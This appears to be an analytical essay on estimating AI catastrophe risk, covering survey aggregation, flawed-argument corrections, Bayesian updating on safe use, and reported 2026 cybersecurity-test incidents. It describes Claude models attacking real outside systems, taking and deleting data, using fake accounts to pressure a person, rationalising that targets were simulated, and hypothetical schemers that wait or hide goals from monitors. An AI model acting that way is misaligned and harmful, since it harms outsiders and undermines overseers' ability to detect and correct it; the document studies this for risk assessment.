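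The arithmetic and geometric means are both reasonable choices, but they answer different questions. The arithmetic mean is the expected risk, so it suits a reader who wants a single probability. The spread helps show what is worth investigating. The geometric mean is more suitable when several people estimate the same quantity and their differences are mostly noise, which was partly true of the survey answers. One suggestion in the discussion was to pool people's estimates of each input geometrically, describe the remaining uncertainty, and then take the arithmetic mean of the resulting risk.

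The 1.6% also depends on the assumption that the six answers are unrelated. Picking each answer separately breaks up any pattern in what one person believes. Another reader imagined one forecaster who gives 10% for all six steps and another who gives 99% for all six. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random produces forecasts that average only 2.6%, because hardly any of them have 99% for all six steps.

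In response to questions, Bates recalculated the results with each respondent's six answers kept together.

| Treatment of the survey answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each respondent's answers together nearly doubled the arithmetic mean, so the answers have a substantial positive correlation. This doesn't prove that the steps themselves are linked, because some people may simply be gloomier than others. But an estimator who mixes answers from different respondents assumes that the correlation is no evidence of such a link.

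The geometric mean was also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, the mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The same 42 people's answers can give estimates from 1.6% to 23%, depending on how one combines them.

### What the product leaves out

None of these calculations allows for the possibility that the whole argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a risk has really calculated the risk *given that the argument is sound*. If A is the event that the argument is sound, the full risk is

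P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | A) × P(A) + P(catastrophe | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of the disaster if it is. The reader's probability should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

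AI estimates involve much larger numbers, but the same thing can happen. Suppose the first factor is 2% and the second 2.5%, for a product of 0.05%. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the argument behind them is flawed, and a 3% risk of catastrophe if it is. The total is

95% × 0.05% + 5% × 3% = 0.0475% + 0.15% ≈ 0.2%

The estimate with a residual term is four times the product alone. The residual term covers the risk from everything the product leaves out, and it accounts for three-quarters of the total.

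Serious arguments do fail, so a 5% chance of a flaw may be less pessimistic than it sounds. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to get the arithmetic right, make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases.

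"Probing the Improbable" divides flaws in a risk estimate into three kinds. The background theory may be inadequate, the model built on it may omit something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model ignored reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. In an AI estimate, a mistaken view of how training shapes a model's goals would be a failure of theory. A missing route to catastrophe, or factors that use different definitions of "misaligned", would be a failure of the model.

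Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. One analysis found that the risk of a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory turning the Earth into "strange matter" was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times that limit. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the safety argument didn't account for a bias in the evidence. Their corrected estimate was still tiny, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a real danger. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs a separate number for the risk if the argument fails.

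That number is the hardest to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody had much idea what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. They asked instead how low it would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. An AI developer could do the same. In the example above, keeping the total risk to at most 0.1% would require the risk given a flawed argument to be about 1% or less. The developer could then try to defend that figure.

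Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in the argument for a mid-range estimate could as easily mean the true risk is lower as higher. But if an argument puts a risk near zero, almost any other value is higher, so the correction matters far more for a developer's "very low" than for a forecast like Carlsmith's. If the product were 5% instead of 0.05%, the same doubts would barely change it, giving a total of 4.9%.

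The idea has since appeared in legal scholarship. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that a physicist who worked on the CERN safety case spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It argues that such a number isn't robust, because the chance that the number is wrong is much larger.

A second, independent argument for the 0.05% can shrink the residual term. If each argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%, and the total falls from 0.2% to just under 0.06%. The second argument adds little if both rest on the same premise, such as that the model can't deceive its testers. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" assesses it objectively.

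Omitted scenarios need their own treatment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) discusses "completeness uncertainties" and using bounding analyses for risks that a plant model doesn't include. A bounding analysis calculates how large an omitted risk could plausibly be, without modelling it in detail. Anthropic's formula takes a step in this direction by including terms for unlisted routes and for engineered misalignment, but the company rated both in words and gave no bound.

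### When halving a factor halves the risk

The two-step estimate multiplies the probability of a misaligned model, p, by a factor for the harm that follows, q. If a developer halves p in every state of the world, the risk given by the product alone also halves, however strongly p and q depend on each other, because the average of (p/2) × q is half the average of pq.

Halving either factor no longer halves the total once there is a residual term. In the example with a total of 0.2%, halving the first factor lowers the product to 0.025% and the total to about 0.17%, a reduction of only about 12%. Halving the chance that the argument is flawed lowers the total to about 0.12%, a reduction of about 37%. Like the earlier allowance for shared faults, the residual term sets a minimum for the total, here 0.15%, however small either factor becomes.

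The effect also depends on where the improvement happens. Suppose we are 90% confident that a developer's safety methods work. If they do, p is 5% and q is 1%. If they don't, p is 45% and q is 50%. The average of p is then 9%, and each case contributes half of it. The table shows three ways to reduce this average to 4.5%.

| Change to p | If the methods work | If they don't | First factor | Risk |
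| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 45% | 9% | 2.30% |
| Halves in both states | 2.5% | 22.5% | 4.5% | 1.15% |
| Falls to zero if the methods work | 0% | 45% | 4.5% | 2.25% |
| Falls to zero if they don't | 5% | 0% | 4.5% | 0.05% |

Halving the probability of a misaligned model can thus reduce the risk by 2%, 50% or 98%. The 2% case is a real danger, because a developer will find it easiest to fix the problems that its existing methods reveal. If those methods don't work, the fixes may do nothing. The alignment team could truthfully report that it had halved the chance of a misaligned model, even though the risk had barely changed.

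Halving a failure rate doesn't always halve the second factor either. With the earlier one-in-20-million chance of catastrophe per use, halving the rate almost exactly halves the conditional harm over a million uses, from 4.9% to 2.5%. Over 100 million uses, it lowers the conditional harm only from 99.3% to 92%, because at least one catastrophe is still likely across so many uses.

Improving one factor can change the other. A developer that trusts its model more may give it more access or less supervision. If the developer halves the probability of misalignment but then doubles the expected harm from a misaligned model by relaxing safeguards to save time or money, the overall risk stays the same.

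### What an estimator should report

An estimate is much easier to check if it includes the possibilities behind its two averages. The earlier product of 0.05%, for example, came from factors of 2% and 2.5%, which might each be a rounded average over two states.

| State | Credence | First factor | Second factor | Risk in this state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and safeguards work about as well as the developer thinks | 95% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
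| A capable misaligned model can defeat both | 5% | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Average | | 1.95% | 2.45% | 0.31% |

The correct risk is 0.31%, six times the product. Naming the states also makes it clear which assumptions readers can dispute. Someone who thinks the second state has a 10% probability can change that one number and get 0.61%, without guessing how much each average should change. The two risks, 0.01% and 6%, show how valuable it would be to learn which state is real, which was Bates's point about the house.

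The estimator should also state the joint assumption, which here is that the two factors are always high together or low together. With the same separate beliefs about each factor, assuming that only one can be high at a time gives 0.03%, and assuming independence gives 0.05%. An estimator who can't defend any particular assumption can report the whole range from 0.03% to 0.31%. A report by Tucker, Ginzburg, Oberkampf and several co-authors reviews methods for calculating such bounds when analysts know little or nothing about the dependence between their inputs.

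The residual term's 5% chance of a flawed argument partly reflected the worry that tests and safeguards might fail together. The table now has a row for that, so keeping the full 5% would count the worry twice. If 2% is left for everything else, still with a 3% risk, the total is 98% × 0.31% + 2% × 3% = 0.36%.

Finally, the estimator should vary the weakest inputs and report how much the total changes. If the credence in the second state could reasonably be from 2% to 10%, and the remaining chance of a flaw from 1% to 5%, the total ranges from about 0.16% to 0.73%. The estimator could then report a risk of "about 0.4%, with a range of 0.2% to 0.7%, almost all of it from cases where our tests and safeguards fail together or our argument is wrong".

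## What does a record without catastrophe say about each factor?

Every week that people use a model without a catastrophe is evidence about the model, but the strength of that evidence depends on how soon a misaligned model would have caused one. Updating the probability of misalignment from this record therefore requires some view of the harm that misalignment would cause.

### Updating on safe weeks

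Let p be the credence that a model is misaligned when people start using it, and let h be the chance that it causes a catastrophe in any one week if it is. Assume that h stays the same, that the weeks are independent, and that an aligned model never causes this kind of catastrophe. A misaligned model then has a (1 − h)ⁿ chance of getting through n weeks safely, while an aligned model is certain to do so. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, gives the new credence:

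P(misaligned | n safe weeks) = p(1 − h)ⁿ / [p(1 − h)ⁿ + 1 − p]

The table starts from an illustrative credence of 10% and adds 100 safe weeks.

| Weekly chance of catastrophe if misaligned | Chance of 100 safe weeks if misaligned | Credence after 100 safe weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9.9% |

Safe use is strong evidence of alignment only if a misaligned model would probably have caused a catastrophe by now. If a misaligned model had a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe each week, it would take about 6,900 weeks without one, or 133 years, to halve the odds that the model is misaligned.

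A developer with good safeguards can easily count the same reassurance twice. Suppose it argues that monitoring and limited access keep h at 0.01%. It can't then cite two safe years as evidence that the model is aligned, because by its own estimate a misaligned model would almost certainly have had two safe years as well. Better safeguards therefore reduce how much anyone can learn about the model from a safe record.

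### Models that wait

If a misaligned model is waiting for a better opportunity, h is zero until that opportunity comes, so (1 − h)ⁿ is 1 and the credence stays at p however many weeks pass. A schemer could behave like this, and so could a model with no long-term plan that misbehaves only in response to an input it hasn't yet received.

An estimator usually has to consider several kinds of misaligned model at once. This invented example divides the 10% among three.

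| Type | Weekly chance of catastrophe | Credence at the start | Credence after 100 safe weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | 5% | 5% | 0.03% |
| Slow | 0.05% | 3% | 3.0% |
| Waiting | 0% for now | 2% | 2.1% |
| All misaligned models | 2.5% at first | 10% | 5.1% |

The record practically rules out the quick type and hardly affects the others. The share of waiting models among the misaligned cases rises from a fifth at the start to two-fifths after 100 weeks. An estimator who used the average rate of 2.5% in the formula, instead of treating each type separately, would get a credence of 0.9%, about a sixth of the correct figure.

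The change in the mix also lowers the second factor. At the start, a misaligned model had a 47% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. After 100 safe weeks, its chance of causing one in the following year is 2.1% if people keep using the model in the same way. The overall risk for that year is therefore 5.1% × 2.1% = 0.11%. Updating the credence but keeping the old second factor would give 2.4%, which is more than 20 times too high.

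But a developer encouraged by two safe years may well give the model more access. Suppose this gives a waiting model the opportunity it needed, so that it now has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. The second factor is then 27% and the risk is 1.4%, 13 times the figure for unchanged use. Waiting models account for nearly all of this risk. They contribute slightly more than they would have if the developer had granted the same access on the first day, because the two safe years raised the probability that the model is a waiting one from 2% to 2.1%.

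### The least favourable prior

A real assessor would struggle to defend a division into 5%, 3% and 2%. Software engineers have a method for this situation, called conservative Bayesian inference. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) credits Bishop and colleagues with developing it for safety-critical software, and applies it to robots whose operators will in effect only ever collect data free of catastrophic failures. Such data can only increase confidence, which is the paper's reason for keeping the inference conservative.

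The assessor first states only what they can justify, such as 90% confidence that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors (complete sets of starting beliefs about the failure rate) are consistent with that statement. The method updates each prior on the failure-free record and reports the worst result. Taking the worst case after updating avoids the brittleness that Popov found in the cautious two-channel model.

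Suppose an assessor says only that a model has a 90% chance of being aligned, and that a misaligned one would have some constant weekly rate of harm, h. The worst prior then puts the remaining 10% on a single value of h. If that value is high, 100 safe weeks make misalignment very unlikely, and if it is very low, even a misaligned model will probably do no harm soon. The worst value therefore lies in between, and it depends on the question being asked.

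| Question after 100 safe weeks | Worst weekly rate | Worst-case answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the model misaligned? | Close to zero | 10% |
| Will it cause a catastrophe next week? | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| Will it cause one in the next 100 weeks? | 0.72% | 2.6% |
| Will it cause one in the next 1,000 weeks? | 0.25% | 7.3% |

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that whether a prior is conservative depends partly on the claim the assessor wants to make. Here the record supports quite a strong claim about next week but none about whether the model is misaligned. The claim weakens as the assessor looks further ahead, and for a future ten times as long as the record, the worst case is not far below the original 10%.

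The worst case for next week is at most p / [(1 − p) × e × n], where e is about 2.72. Doubling the length of the record, n, halves this limit, and halving p, the credence that the model is misaligned, very nearly halves it too. An assessor who could defend a credence of 1% instead of 10% would get a limit of about 0.004%. Evidence of alignment and evidence from safe use reinforce each other in this calculation, and the assessor does not have to estimate the second factor separately.

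All of this assumes a constant rate and independent weeks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes the independence assumption by calculating the worst-case confidence in a failure bound when test results may be correlated. A model that is waiting for a good opportunity is an extreme case of such correlation. If it has had no good opportunity in 100 weeks, those weeks amount to a single uninformative test. An assessor who can't rule out such a model, and who expects it to get an opportunity, is left with a worst case of 10% for every question in the table.

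### METR's use of the record

METR relied partly on a safe record when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

The lack of dramatic demonstrations is evidence about the second factor, the harm a misaligned model could do. METR objected that Anthropic offered very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five of them at first said that the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months or already could, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. Users look hard for impressive new abilities, so weeks without a demonstration of one partly make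 up for the weak survey. But those weeks can't show what a model would do if it were hiding an ability.

The lack of major incidents is evidence about both factors, but a few weeks is a short time. With the three types above, four safe weeks would lower the credence only from 10% to about 9.2%. But that calculation understates the evidence from public use, because many people use the model at once. If one ordinary request in a million caused visible misbehaviour, someone would probably have noticed it. The record is therefore good evidence against faults that ordinary use triggers and users can see.

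Sabotage need not involve either, and the catastrophe may come much later. If the model had corrupted a safety project in its first week of use, there might still have been no major incident by the time METR finished its review. For such harm, h in the formula has to be the chance that the model commits sabotage and somebody notices. Suppose a misaligned model has a 5% chance of committing sabotage each week. If people always notice, 100 weeks without detected sabotage lower a credence in misalignment from 10% to 0.07%. If they notice one case in ten, the credence falls only to 6.3%. METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. This would make sabotage harder and a clean record more informative.

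METR marked only one of Anthropic's four main claims "Uncertain": that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. Weeks of public use without catastrophe can't settle this claim, because a model that could hide its goals from testers could also wait to act on them. METR said it would be less confident without that record, and it rightly did not present the record as proof of alignment.

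A record is also weaker evidence once a developer replaces the model. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to make dangerous goals very unlikely. METR thought the changes in scale and training might be too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance. Suppose a long record has lowered the credence that the old model is misaligned from 10% to 1%. If there is a 70% chance that the new model has the same alignment status as the old one, and otherwise the credence returns to 10%, the credence that the new model is misaligned is 70% × 1% + 30% × 10% = 3.7%.

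METR could not have known about the January incident when it made its statement, because Anthropic found it only in August. The incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so METR's statement about public use was still correct, but a report of "no major incidents" can only cover incidents that someone has noticed.

### What the cybersecurity incidents are evidence of

Serious incidents are more common than catastrophes, so an estimator can often learn more from them than from another safe week. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own cybersecurity tests, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the separate incident at AISI, the institute had provided internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos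 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards in all five incidents.

| Model and test | Evidence about misalignment | Evidence about harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Attacked outsiders after failing to abort its task | Went unnoticed for months |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Recognised that the target was real but assumed it had permission | Took data from a real company and deleted records |
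| Internal research model, Anthropic | Misread signs that the target was real, then stopped on realising | Broke into outside systems, and kept attacking in most reruns |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | Discounted strong evidence that it was acting on real systems | Got into a security company's database |
| Mythos 5, AISI | Used fake accounts to pressure a real person | No real-world harm that AISI could find |

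Whether these incidents count towards the first factor depends on what the models were trying to do, because Anthropic's threat model excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic's first account in July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to operational failures because the models had regularly described the real internet as a simulation. On that reading, the incidents were mostly evidence about security. In early August, AISI's researchers were unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

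In September, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It now identified two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could hurt someone.

Several experiments on Mythos 5 support this. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1%. When researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but acted much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet made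 it abandon its planned attack. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% if three steps earlier.

Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. This conclusion has some of the weaknesses of a safe record, because a hidden goal would have shown up only if it called for something other than finishing the task. The company also trusts the models' written reasoning and answers most, and biased reasoning can distort both. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it its answer was private. Still, recklessness explains the behaviour without any hidden goal, and attacking outsiders to complete a test exercise would be a poor strategy for a model trying to avoid attention.

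In the October assessment, Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities in the AISI incident "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Deceiving an outsider to finish a task is a more serious fault than misjudging whether a target is real, but it isn't evidence of a long-term goal that the model hides from its developer.

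AISI published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the same day. It recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. These findings make an honest mistake much less plausible as the whole explanation, so the incidents fall under the first factor, the probability of a misaligned model.

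The incidents also affected the second factor. Anthropic said they had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known kinds of misalignment could be, though they were not a new kind. It then checked which safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. The fault that made the model misbehave would also have weakened this safeguard, so in this case a single cause raises both factors.

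When Anthropic recreated one kind of test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated. Better training would justify a lower first factor for those models. If they behaved better because they were aware of the test, the drop would be weak evidence about real use and would not justify lowering that factor.

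The earlier table of misalignment types can show how an incident of this kind changes an estimate. Suppose testing has a 30% chance of producing such an incident if the model cheats to succeed at tasks, 5% if it is a schemer (schemers are usually more careful), 1% if it has some other fault, and 0.1% if it is aligned.

| Type | Credence before | Credence after | Conditional harm | Product after |
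| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schemes for long-term goals | 2% | 3.6% | 40% | 1.4% |
| Cheats to succeed at tasks | 8% | 87% | 1% | 0.87% |
| Has some other undesirable disposition | 20% | 7.2% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| All misaligned models | 30% | 97% | 2.4% | 2.3% |

The first factor more than triples, while the second falls from 3.1% to 2.4% because most of the added credence goes to a less dangerous type of misaligned model. The risk rises from 0.94% to 2.3%. If the estimator also learns from the incident that task cheats are three times as dangerous as previously thought, the risk is 4.1%, and more of it comes from task cheats than from schemers.
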